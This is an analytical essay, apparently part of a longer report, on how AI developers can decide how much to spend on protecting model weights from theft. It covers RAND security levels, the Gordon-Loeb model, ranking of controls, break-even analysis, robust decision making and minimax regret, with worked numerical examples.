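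Anthropic has also upgraded its security before it knew whether it had to. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the decision to release Claude Opus 4 under the stricter standard. The company was still testing whether the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It could not rule this out, so it applied the protections as a precaution and kept the option of dropping them if the test results were reassuring. Buying protection first and downgrading later was also the cheapest plan in the previous section's five-year comparison. However, Anthropic acted without a better estimate of what the model could do, so its decision is good evidence that a company can act under uncertainty but only indirect evidence about the value of estimating breach probability.

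The same standard leaves out state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, along with about ten other groups with state-level resources. Anthropic excluded these attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm, not because they were unlikely to try or to succeed. That is a judgement about the size of the loss, and it would no longer hold for a more capable model, even if the attackers and the defences stayed the same.

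### Whether a security level hides a probability

Critics can object that anyone who chooses a security level is implicitly choosing a probability. The nuclear rule requires operators to defend their sites with "high assurance". Anthropic wants developers to argue that theft will not make attackers "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. RAND's definitions are equally vague, and its lists of measures depend on its scores for how likely attacks are to succeed. RAND assigns each defence to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 out of 5 for the attack that the defence should stop. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which extends the scale from weights to research secrets, RAND describes the framework as a tool for working out what security an organisation would probably need if it wanted to stop a certain attacker. The framework does not address whether the organisation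 should want to stop that attacker.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has put a number on one of these labels. By "state-proof" security, which he takes to be roughly SL5, he means that one of China's three highest-priority hacking efforts of the year would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing to steal the weights over two years. If such an effort were certain and a successful theft meant a loss of $10 trillion, the remaining 10 to 20% chance of success would leave the developer with an expected loss of $1 trillion to $2 trillion over the two years, even with the best protection on the scale. Few people would guess that from the word "state-proof". Giving a number also exposed a disagreement, as someone with a background in formal security replied that no measures would give 80% protection against such an attacker for two years.

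Supporters of maximal protection can accept that every security level involves a probability and still argue that a rough bound on it is enough. Suppose that, over two years, a top-priority operation would have a 60% chance of defeating strong protection, and maximal protection would cost $19 billion more than strong protection. The table shows how likely an attempt must be for maximal protection to be worth the extra cost, ignoring other attackers.

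| Chance that maximal protection stops the operation | If the loss is $10 trillion | If the loss is $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.38% | 19% |
| 80% | 0.48% | 24% |
| 41% | 19% | Never worth buying |

With a $10 trillion loss, every estimate in Greenblatt's range supports nearly the same decision. Maximal protection is worth buying if the chance of a top-priority attempt in two years is above about half a percent. To reject it, someone would have to be at least 99.5% confident that no leading state will make a serious attempt on one of the most valuable files in the world. It's hard to see what evidence could support that confidence. Working out whether the probability is 80% or 90% would be wasted effort, at least for this choice.

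With a $200 billion loss, the reply fails because the chance of an attempt has to be above roughly one in five, and informed people could disagree about whether it is. The reply is also weak if maximal protection adds little to strong protection, as in the bottom row, where it stops 41% of operations instead of 40%. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that no system could ever significantly hinder a top-priority state operation. Others thought the measures listed for SL3 were enough to stop every attacker. Both views imply that a developer who already has SL3 would gain almost nothing from the much greater expense of SL5. The most important coarse bound for the argument is therefore on how many more attacks maximal protection would stop, and the experts disagree most about that.

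## The case that careful estimates are needed to spend a limited budget

A developer that accepts the case for maximal protection still has to decide what to buy first. Protecting against top-priority state operations requires many measures for staff, software, hardware and buildings, and no developer can put them all in place at once. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers could make some improvements fairly quickly with a coordinated effort, but securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. People who favour careful estimates think a developer needs numbers to decide which measure should come first, how much to spend on it, and when further measures are no longer worth the money.

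Deciding when to stop is especially hard without them. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that a break-in shows a system was insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure, because the attack may simply not have happened yet. Nothing can therefore refute the claim that a certain measure is necessary. If a developer with eight layers of security suffers no theft, its staff can't tell whether five would have been enough. A newly discovered attack can add a measure to the list, but no event can take one off, so the list only grows and nobody has a systematic way to put it in order. (Herley used a six-character lower-case password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, and even that doesn't refute the claim that longer passwords are necessary.)

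### How much to spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, set out what is still the standard model of how much a company should spend on security. Let v be the breach probability with no added spending, L the loss from a breach and z the added spending. In the simpler of their two versions, the spending lowers the breach probability to

v ÷ (az + 1)ᵇ,

where a and b describe how well the money works. Each dollar helps less than the one before. (Gordon and Loeb counted the chance of an attempt as part of L. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later guide to the model, includes it in v, which makes v an ordinary breach probability.) The company wants the lowest total of spending and expected loss, which is

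z + vL ÷ (az + 1)ᵇ.

It should keep spending for as long as the next dollar cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar. The next dollar saves abvL ÷ (az + 1)ᵇ⁺¹, and setting this equal to 1 gives

best z = [(abvL)^(1/(b + 1)) − 1] ÷ a.

If abvL is below 1, even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, so the company should add nothing.

The model's well-known result is that the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. Let s = az + 1. At the best level of spending, z equals (s − 1) ÷ a and vL equals sᵇ⁺¹ ÷ ab, so spending as a share of the expected loss is b(s − 1) ÷ sᵇ⁺¹. This share is largest when s = 1 + 1/b, where it equals (b ÷ (b + 1))ᵇ⁺¹. That is 25% if b is 1 and about 30% if b is 2, and it approaches 1/e as b grows. Gordon and Loeb prove the same limit for their second version. A company with an expected loss of $200 million a year should therefore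 spend at most about $74 million a year to reduce it, if its spending works in one of these two ways.

When b is 1, the best spending is (√(avL) − 1) ÷ a, which grows roughly with the square root of the expected loss. A developer that estimates the breach probability at four times its true value will therefore spend roughly twice as much as it should. The table assumes a $200 billion loss, a true breach probability of 15%, and a value of a at which the first $0.5 billion halves that probability, as strong protection did in the three-option example.

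| Estimated breach probability | Yearly spending based on the estimate ($ billion) | Total expected cost per year, given a true 15% ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75% | 1.4 | 9.2 |
| 7.5% | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| 15% | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| 60% | 7.2 | 9.2 |

A fourfold error in either direction costs the developer about $1.9 billion a year, which would pay for a lot of research. A twofold error costs about $0.5 billion, or less than 7% of the total. Under this model, it is therefore worth getting the estimate right to within about a factor of two, but there is little reason to make it much more precise.

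A higher breach probability doesn't always justify more spending. In the second version of Gordon and Loeb's model, very exposed information is extremely expensive to protect, and in one numerical example the company should spend nothing if the breach probability is below about 10% or above about 70%. Similarly, in the worked example in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a manufacturer spends $4 million to protect a $100 million database with a 20% chance of a breach, but only $3 million on an equally valuable one with an 80% chance, because the first few million dollars reduce the risk much more for the more vulnerable database. Gordon and Loeb conclude that a company should consider how much its spending reduces the expected loss, not how large the loss or vulnerability was initially.

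Their model excludes catastrophic losses, the case that matters most for model weights. They assume that the loss is smaller than some very large number, and say that they don't intend the model for national or public assets or other circumstances "where a loss could be catastrophic". Nobody is indifferent to risk when so much is at stake, and a company that dislikes risk should spend more than the formula recommends. So the 37% limit isn't an argument against maximal protection for an AI model that could help someone cause a catastrophe. It is more relevant to a theft that would only let a competitor catch up.

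Suppose the developer applies the formula to a $10 trillion loss anyway. The best amount to spend is $9.5 billion a year if the breach probability is 2%, and about $38 billion if it is 30%. In the three-option example, maximal protection at $10 billion a year was the best choice across that range, partly because the developer had nothing stronger to buy. If more money always buys a little more safety, an estimate still has some value, however large the loss.

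Security may not be that smooth, however. Japan's government is introducing a scheme that rates companies' security from three stars to five. Kanai and Matsuura (2026), in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI’s New Rating System*, argue that models in which spending varies smoothly can't adequately explain how companies choose among a few fixed ratings. In their model, companies get some benefits only when their spending passes the threshold for the next rating. RAND's levels are similarly stepped, and a developer choosing among a few steps again has to compare its estimate with switching points.

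The 37% limit also depends on the shape of the curve. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed a curve that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and justifies spending up to 50% of the expected loss. Under slightly looser conditions, the figure comes close to 100%. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), later work proved that the limit holds as long as each dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. That condition may not hold for model weights, because if a thief can use any of several holes, closing the last one could help more than closing the first. The 2022 paper also adds an attacker who responds to the defences, and finds that the defender's best choice may then be to spend as much as the whole potential loss.

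### Which controls to buy first

A hypothetical developer has $100 million to spend and needs to rank its options. Its security team has estimated the path shares, meaning the fraction of the total breach probability that comes through each route.

| Path | Share of total | Available control | Cost | Cut in total breach probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 40% | A: halves this path | $60 million | 20% |
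| Suppliers | 30% | C: halves this path | $60 million | 15% |
| Remote intrusion | 20% | B: cuts this path by 80% | $40 million | 16% |
| Compute providers | 10% | None | – | – |

A and B together use up the budget and remove 36% of the total breach probability. B and C together cost the same as A and B but remove 31%. A and C would cost $120 million, which is over budget, so the developer should buy A and B.

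If the team has swapped the first two shares, and suppliers actually account for 40% and insiders for 30%, B and C become the better pair by the same margin. But if the shares are right and the total breach probability is twice what the team thought, A and B remain the better pair, because every control prevents twice as many thefts. Two experts who put the total at 2% and 30% would buy the same two controls if they agreed on the path shares and on how well the controls work.

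The developer buys B regardless, because it fits the budget alongside either A or C. It only needs to find out whether A or C prevents more thefts. If the two controls are equally effective, that depends on whether insiders or suppliers are the larger path to theft. The controls' effects matter just as much. If A cut the insider path by 35% instead of half, it would prevent only 14% of all thefts, and C would be the better buy even with the original shares.

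The total breach probability does matter for the size of the budget. Once the developer has A and B, adding C for another $60 million is worthwhile if the expected loss before any of these purchases is above $400 million a year. If a theft would cause a $2 billion loss, the breach probability must be above 20%, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it is that high. If the loss would be $200 billion, the probability only has to be above 0.2%. A supporter of maximal protection could fairly reply that a $100 million budget is too small in the second case, and that the developer should ask for more money instead of ranking controls.

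Engineers' time is limited too. Suppose the board approves all three controls, but the company has only one team of engineers, who need six months to install each. Installing them in the order A, B, C instead of C, B, A avoids 5% of a year's expected loss, which is $1 billion if the expected loss is $20 billion a year.

Many companies rank risks by size and ignore what it costs to reduce them. *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (Cox, 2012) tested this practice in simulations. Simple formulas based on size achieved as little as 60% of the largest risk reduction possible for the same money. Ranking by risk reduction per dollar achieved 98 to 100%, except with the smallest budgets. In the example above, a developer that ranked the paths by size would buy A, find that it couldn't afford C, and perhaps stop there, having removed 20% of the breach probability.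 If it ranked them by reduction per dollar, it would buy B and then A, and remove 36%.

### When controls interact

Cox's simulations and the ranking example assumed that controls don't affect each other, but real controls often do. Two measures against insiders might each stop half of them. Together they would stop three quarters if they worked independently, but only half if they caught the same people.

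Attackers can also change their route. Suppose that half of the thefts A prevents happen through suppliers instead. A then removes only 10% of the total, and B and C become a better pair than A and B, removing 31% rather than 26%. A and C would now remove 30% together, although their separate reductions add up to only 25%. A list with one score per control can't represent the extra 5 percentage points, which come from C also stopping half of the thieves who had switched to suppliers.

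Path shares become less useful when the probabilities are high. If a state has an independent 60% chance of success through each of two paths, its total chance is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. Halving the chance on one path lowers the total by only 12 percentage points, to 72%, because the other path is still open. Halving it on the second path as well lowers the total by another 21 points. The finding that the total doesn't affect the ranking is therefore reliable only when the probabilities are small, and they may not be small for the most capable attackers.

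Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, recommends comparing whole sets of controls instead of working down a ranked list. That is manageable with three controls, but twenty controls can form more than a million sets, and the developer would need to estimate how the controls in each set interact. Cox's objection to ranking is correct, but comparing sets requires more estimates than simple ranking does.

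Some controls reduce the need for estimates because they cover every path. A limit on how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights might make theft harder for insiders, suppliers and remote intruders alike. If it cut the risk from every path by 40%, it would cut the total risk by 40% whatever the path shares were. At a price of $100 million, it would beat both pairs in the example. A developer with little confidence in its path shares has good reason to look for such controls first, though it would still need to know roughly how well they work.

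### Where the path shares could come from

Ekelund and Iskoujina (2019), in *Cybersecurity Economics*, studied an international financial company that protected one of its assets with antivirus software, a firewall, two-factor authentication and a fraud detection system. The last three cost £1.1 million a year to run. The researchers used records of past incidents to simulate a year's losses a thousand times, and looked for the level of protection that minimised the sum of defence costs and losses. AI developers have no record of model weight thefts, so their estimates must come largely from experts who consider an attack one step at a time.

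*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method of this kind for estimating how much AI adds to other risks, such as cybercrime.

1. Choose the scenarios. Each one combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. The categories suggested for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, from which the analysts select the most relevant.
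2. Break each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that every step of an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers without AI, using past incidents, statistics and expert review.
4. Choose evidence about what AI systems can do. For now, this means scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
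5. Ask experts how the quantities would change if attackers had an AI system that could complete tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them.
6. Combine the answers by simulation. A computer draws a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges, calculates the resulting risk, and repeats this many times to produce a range of outcomes.

The arithmetic in the last step would also apply to theft of weights. If an attempt needs several steps to succeed, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Suppose a spy agency has a 30% chance of recruiting an employee with access, the employee then has a 20% chance of copying the weights unnoticed, and there is a 50% chance of getting the copy out. The insider path then has a 3% chance of success. If a separate path through a supplier has a 2% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 −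 0.97 × 0.98, or about 4.9%. The insider path accounts for roughly 60% of the risk and the supplier path for 40%. Halving the probability of any one of the three insider steps halves the probability of the whole path, so the developer can spend its money on whichever step is cheapest to halve.

So far, Murray and colleagues have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks that use AI. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covers nine such scenarios, including ransomware and attacks on infrastructure, but none is theft of model weights. The method's fourth and fifth steps measure how much AI helps attackers, whereas a developer choosing between controls mainly needs to know how much each control hinders them. A single scenario can also take experts up to a month of part-time work.

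Two simplifications would matter more for theft of model weights than for ordinary cybercrime. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average outcome, so the method probably underestimates risks in which rare, extreme outcomes cause most of the damage. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such risks separately. They also make no allowance for routes the analysts haven't thought of, which in effect gives those routes a path share of zero, even though a state with years to prepare may well choose one.

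### Whether anyone can check the numbers

Murray and colleagues argue that numerical estimates are valuable even when they are wrong, because people can discover the error. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage from a type of attack tenfold, and recorded yearly damage stays the same, analysts have a reason to review the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute, as is RAND's wording for SL4, "can likely thwart most". The companion paper adds that published figures let experts see exactly where they disagree, as happened when Greenblatt put a number on "state-proof" security.

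This partly answers Herley's complaint that nobody can refute a security claim. Herley notes that a prediction with no time limit can come true but can never fail. A breach probability always refers to a stated period, but testing it could take many years. Even if every theft came to light, five leading developers would need about six years without a theft to rule out an annual breach probability of 10% with 95% confidence, and about thirty years to rule out 2%. By then, the attackers and the defences would have changed.

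Estimates of single steps are much easier to check. Suppose the security team believes a skilled intruder has a 10% chance of getting past a control, and the developer hires testers who make ten independent attempts. If the estimate is right, the chance that four or more succeed is only about 1.3%, so four successes would be a strong reason to revise the estimate. Tests like this measure how well controls work, but they can't show how often a foreign intelligence service will try to recruit an employee instead of a supplier. The ranking and the path shares depend on both.

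Expert review can catch some errors that testing can't. Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after secretly altering three of them and the reasons for those three. The expert objected to all three. That is encouraging, but it was only one expert, and agreement among experts doesn't prove that they are right. Murray and colleagues accept this and want to register predictions before experiments that could contradict them. For now, the companion paper advises against using its exact figures to make decisions, and presents comparisons within and between its scenarios as a proof of concept. Comparisons could be enough for a developer that only wants to rank its controls, if someone produced them for theft of weights.

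## The case for rough estimates and decision rules that tolerate error

A developer choosing between two levels of protection only has to know whether the breach probability is above or below the point where the better choice changes. People who take a middle position in the dispute would estimate the probability just precisely enough to tell. If the evidence is too weak even for that, they would look for a choice that works acceptably across the range of plausible probabilities.

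In the three-option example, a developer facing a $200 billion loss should prefer maximal to strong protection if the breach probability is above 11.9%. If every value from 2% to 30% is equally likely, learning the exact probability would be worth about $1.4 billion a year. A study that revealed only whether it was above or below 11.9% would be worth just as much, because it would lead to the same purchase.

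Mistakes near the switching point also cost little. If the true value is within one percentage point of 11.9%, choosing wrongly between strong and maximal protection costs at most $0.8 billion a year, but if it is 25%, choosing strong protection costs $10.5 billion a year more than necessary.

Coarse bands may therefore be good enough. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by other researchers to rate AI risks in bands that span orders of magnitude. A developer that knew only that its breach probability was between 1% and 10% would still know to buy strong protection if a theft would cost $200 billion, and maximal protection if it would cost $10 trillion.

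### Break-even analysis

American government agencies often have to decide on a regulation whose benefits they can't measure. In *The Limits of Quantification*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2014) recommends break-even analysis, which means working out how large the benefits would have to be to justify the costs. A developer can use this method to compare maximal with strong protection in four steps.

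1. Find the extra cost of the stronger option. Here it is $9.5 billion a year.
2. Estimate the other quantities as well as possible. Here they are a $200 billion loss and a further 40% of thefts prevented.
3. Divide the extra cost by the product of the loss and the extra share prevented. The result is the break-even probability, which is the familiar switching point of 11.9%.
4. Ask whether the evidence puts the true value above or below that figure.

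If the developer is more confident about the breach probability, it can solve for a different unknown. At 15% a year, maximal protection is worth buying if a theft would cost more than about $158 billion. If the loss is also known to be $200 billion, maximal protection is worth buying if it prevents at least an extra 32% of thefts.

The fourth step still needs evidence. Sunstein (2013), in *Nonquantifiable*, considers the method most useful when an agency can name a lower or upper bound. Writing about financial regulation, he accepts that it falls short of a full cost-benefit analysis but argues that it still tests whether a measure would improve welfare. He adds that in rare cases an agency may know too little to use even this method. A developer would be in that position if nobody could put any bound on how many more thefts maximal protection would prevent.

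Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, applied break-even analysis to the $75 billion a year that they estimated the United States had added to domestic counterterrorism spending after September 11, 2001. The table shows how many attacks a year would have to occur without any counterterrorism measures to justify the added spending, assuming it halved the risk.

| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed |
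|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing (2013) | $500 million | 300 a year |
| London bombings (2005) | $5 billion | 30 a year |
| September 11 attacks | $200 billion | 3 every four years |
| Nuclear bomb at a major port | $1 trillion | 1 every seven years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station, New York | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years |

Mueller and Stewart concluded that the increase was probably too large. They counted 54 known cases of Islamist terrorists planning or carrying out violence in the United States in the twelve years after 2001, with 19 deaths in total. This makes the first three rows implausible. The last two depend on the chance of a nuclear attack, which is hard to estimate from a count of small plots. Mueller and Stewart consider such an attack very unlikely, but anyone who put the chance of the New York attack above 3% a year would find the spending justified.

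Theft of model weights resembles the bottom rows more than the top ones, and a developer has even less evidence to work with. Mueller and Stewart doubt that there were many secret plots, partly because police agencies usually publicise the ones they stop, but nobody can assume that thefts of model weights are disclosed as openly.

Their treatment of existing defences is easier to copy. They assumed that older measures and an alert public already cut the risk by 45%, and credited the new spending with only a further 50%. They also cite a study of shopping centres in which the cheapest measure, reporting suspicious packages, cut the risk by 60%, while costly bag searches at the entrances cut it by 15%. A developer that credited maximal protection with thefts that strong protection would already prevent would calculate a break-even probability of 5.6%, less than half the correct 11.9%.

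### Testing a plan against many futures

Break-even analysis is awkward to use when several quantities are uncertain at once. Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for such cases. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as running the analysis "backward", because it starts with a plan instead of a forecast.

1. The people involved agree on their goals, the available choices and the main uncertainties.
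2. Analysts use a computer model to calculate how each plan performs under hundreds or thousands of different sets of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that distinguish the plan's failures from its successes.
4. The decision-makers compare the plans, judge whether fixing a weakness is worth the cost, and repeat the process with any improved plan.

In 2007, the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee that helped insurers pay for very large terrorist attacks. RAND modelled what the guarantee would cost taxpayers under thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing over $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to pay. Two government bodies had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that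 Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners. According to Lempert and colleagues, almost any other assumption about those payments would have reversed the answer. Congress renewed the guarantee. This account comes from the method's developers, but it shows how people who rely on a forecast can focus on the wrong uncertainty.

The method can be applied on a small scale to the three-option example. Suppose the breach probability might be 2%, 10% or 30%, and the loss might be $20 billion, $200 billion or $2 trillion. Maximal protection might cost $5 billion or $20 billion a year and cut the breach probability by 70% or 90%. Combining these values gives 36 possible futures. An option passes in a future if its total expected cost is no more than twice that of the cheapest option.

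Strong protection passes in 30 futures, baseline in 22 and maximal protection in 20. Strong protection fails in the other six futures, all of which have maximal protection cutting the breach probability by 90% and an expected loss at baseline of at least $40 billion a year. If maximal protection cuts the breach probability by only 70%, strong protection passes in every future. So the developer has a good reason to investigate how well maximal protection would work, a reason it might have missed while arguing about the breach probability.

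The pass counts deserve little weight because they would change if the analyst included more futures with very large losses, and because a small failure counts the same as a large one. For example, baseline passes more often than maximal protection, but in its worst future it costs $600 billion a year when $65 billion would have been enough.

Analysts can also test plans that change over time. RAND examined a southern Californian water agency's 25-year plan, which missed its cost goal in about 120 of 200 futures. When RAND added a check every five years, with corrective action if the gap between supply and demand had grown too large, the number fell to about 30. A developer could buy strong protection and decide in advance what would trigger an upgrade, such as signs of a state-backed intrusion. But a developer can't recall stolen weights the way the water agency could correct a shortage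 after noticing it, so the triggers would have to come early enough to leave time to build better defences.

### Minimising regret

Minimax regret is a simpler rule that accounts for the size of mistakes. The decider works out each option's regret, or opportunity loss, for every possibility and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The table applies the rule to a $200 billion loss and a breach probability of either 5% or 25%.

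| Regret per year ($ billion) | If p is 5% | If p is 25% | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.5 | 35 | 35 |
| Strong | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Maximal | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 |

Under this rule, the developer chooses maximal protection. At worst, it wastes $5.5 billion a year on defences it didn't need, compared with the $10.5 billion it could lose by relying on strong protection. The developer can make this choice without judging which breach probability is more likely. If it could also buy the $3 billion package that cuts the breach probability by three quarters, it should choose that instead, because the package is never more than $0.5 billion worse than the best available option.

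The rule still requires some estimation, because the ends of the range determine the answer. In the choice between strong and maximal protection, minimising the largest regret amounts to comparing the midpoint of the range with the switching point of 11.9%. A range of 2% to 30% leads to maximal protection because its midpoint is 16%, while a range of 2% to 20% leads to strong protection because its midpoint is 11%.

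A more cautious decision-maker might choose the option with the lowest expected cost in the worst case. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, recommend this for defence against terrorists when the defender knows only a set of possible attack probabilities. Under this rule, the choice between strong and maximal protection depends only on the top of the range. The decision-maker would choose maximal protection for 2% to 20% as well, because it has the lower expected cost at 20%. Two developers who agree on the evidence could therefore buy different protection because they use different rules.

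Both rules give a lot of weight to extreme possibilities. The regret from maximal protection can't exceed its price, $10 billion a year, but the regret from strong protection has no such limit. If the developer adds a $10 trillion loss to the list, strong protection's largest regret rises to $990.5 billion a year, and minimax regret selects maximal protection even if that loss is extremely unlikely. Someone who rejects the case for maximal protection could still end up choosing it under minimax regret, unless they first decide which losses are too improbable to include.

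### What limits precision

Experience with terrorism suggests that a developer who wanted to avoid these rules would find it hard to get a much better estimate. In the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), an expert committee judged the department's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes to be near the state of the art. These models drew on extensive data, and researchers had checked them against real events. The committee found none of the department's other risk methods adequate for supporting decisions. Terrorist attacks were too rare to provide reliable probabilities, and intelligent adversaries could adjust to whatever the department did.

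The department's model of biological terrorism needed far more expert estimates than the limited knowledge of the subject could support, and it was too complex to validate. Some of the department's models also produced results that looked more precise than they were. Similarly, an analyst could divide the theft of model weights into hundreds of steps, calculate a figure to several decimal places, and still know no more about which level of protection to buy.

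Companies and governments also each lack some of the information needed for a full estimate. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence about malicious actors.

Attackers who adapt cause a different kind of error. Homeland Security calculated risk as threat (the chance of an attack) × vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) × consequence (the harm it does). The committee considered this framework broadly sound and blamed the way the department applied it. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objects to the formula itself, partly because it doesn't adjust for connections between its terms.

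Suppose a developer's defences contain a hole half the time. An attack succeeds 40% of the time when there is a hole and never otherwise, so testers who attack at random times report a 20% success rate. A spy agency watches the company and attacks only when it finds a hole, so its chance of attacking is 50%. Multiplying 50% by the testers' 20% gives a breach probability of 10%, but the true figure is 20%, because the agency attacks only when its chance of success is 40%. If the loss is $200 billion, the developer would buy strong protection at a breach probability of 10% and maximal protection at 20%.

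Brown and Cox show that past success rates can also lead defenders to choose the wrong control. In their invented data, type B attacks worked about twice as often as type A when the same kind of attacker tried both, succeeding 91% of the time against 50% for elite attackers and 10% against 5% for ordinary ones. Yet type A had the higher overall success rate, 46% against 11%, because elite attackers had carried out nearly all the type A attacks. A defender who blocked type A because of its higher overall rate would push elite attackers towards type B, which works better for them.

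An estimate can even change the attack. If thieves learn which route a developer considers safest, they may use it because they expect fewer guards there. Brown and Cox describe attackers who avoid whatever the defender ranks as most likely, which makes the ranking wrong however good the experts are. They were replying to Ezell and colleagues, who saw no fundamental difference between estimating the probability of an attack and that of an engineering failure. Ezell and colleagues have a point, since people can bet on what a spy agency will do as well as on whether a pump will fail, but the agency can change its plans if it learns the estimate.

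Cox recommends predicting the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choosing the defence with the best outcome. Suppose a thief has a 30% chance of success through an insider and a 20% chance through a supplier, and always takes the better route. Halving the chance of success through a supplier achieves nothing, because the thief would use an insider anyway. Halving the chance through an insider makes the thief switch to a supplier, which lowers the thief's chance of success from 30% to 20%. The developer can choose correctly if it knows which route is easier, even if both percentages are rather inaccurate. Brown and Cox similarly suggest that a partial understanding of the attacker's options may be enough to find the best strategy.

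The developer still has to choose something in the meantime. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, argues that risk management in general has to use the necessary probabilities, even though they are often imprecise and contested, when doing nothing is one of the options.

### When an estimate is very low

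Supporters of maximal protection can point out that a security team with a very low estimate has to raise it to allow for flaws in its own analysis. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general formula:

probability of the event = (probability if the analysis is sound × chance that it is sound) + (probability if the analysis is flawed × chance that it is flawed).

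Suppose a risk model puts the annual breach probability at 0.1%, but there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the probability is 10%. The overall probability is then 0.1% × 0.9 + 10% × 0.1, or about 1.1%. More than nine tenths of that comes from the chance that the model is wrong. Using 1.1% instead of 0.1% changes the developer's choice from baseline to strong protection if the loss is $200 billion, and from strong to maximal protection if it is $10 trillion.

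Refining the model further would hardly help. If better data lowered its estimate from 0.1% to 0.01%, the total would fall only from 1.09% to 1.01%. Halving the chance that the model is wrong would lower the total to about 0.6%. Ord and colleagues suggest adding a second, independent argument for the same conclusion. If two analyses each had a 10% chance of being flawed, and their flaws were unrelated, the chance that both were flawed would be 1% and the total about 0.2%. Real analyses of weight theft might share many of their flaws, however, because two teams that don't know about an attack will both leave it out.

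A 10% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues say an analysis can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. If a security team were 97% sure of its general assumptions about attackers, 95% sure that its model represented the company's systems well enough, and 98% sure of its arithmetic, there would still be about a 10% chance that at least one was wrong. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found error rates of around 88% in working spreadsheets, and a study that found mistakes in roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from two leading journals. Many of those errors were presumably harmless, so these figures don't directly give the chance that an estimate is badly wrong.

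The developer also has to guess the probability of a breach if the model is wrong, but it can find a break-even value for that too. With a $200 billion loss, it should buy more than baseline protection if that probability is above about 4%. With a $10 trillion loss, it should buy maximal protection if the probability is above about 1.5%. Because 10% and 20% are both above these thresholds, the developer doesn't need to know which is right.

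This argument has little effect on moderate estimates. If a model's estimate is 15%, a 10% chance that the true value is instead 5% (or 25%) changes the overall estimate by only one percentage point. The effect is larger for smaller estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies the argument to courts judging dangerous experiments, mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of an argument, so such a figure shows only that the risk is negligible if the physicist's argument is right.

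### Estimates that inform a decision without fixing it

Koessler and colleagues propose a way for companies to use estimates they don't fully trust. They write about decisions to develop and release AI models, but the same approach could work for protecting weights. A company would first set risk thresholds, limits on how likely and how severe a harm may be. These would help it set capability thresholds, the points at which a model can do something dangerous enough to need extra safety measures. It would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because it can test a model's abilities more reliably than it can estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

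Rough risk estimates would fill a gap in policies that tie security to capability. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have other defences. A company could use a rough risk estimate to check whether a threshold is badly placed, without letting the estimate determine where to move it. It could also keep the threshold if it had good reasons to distrust the estimate.

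They also suggest some direct uses for estimates. If an estimate exceeded a risk threshold, the company might have to run further tests or tell its board or a regulator, either of which might have a veto. If a developer with a $200 billion loss at stake estimated a breach probability above 11.9%, its board could have to consider maximal protection and commission an outside review. The company wouldn't automatically have to spend $10 billion a year.

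Other industries have rules that leave similar room for error. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, operators in many industries must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further measures is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The upper limit is a hundred times the lower one, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three will often lead to the same obligations. Critics call the standard vague, and there is much room to disagree about what counts as "grossly disproportionate".

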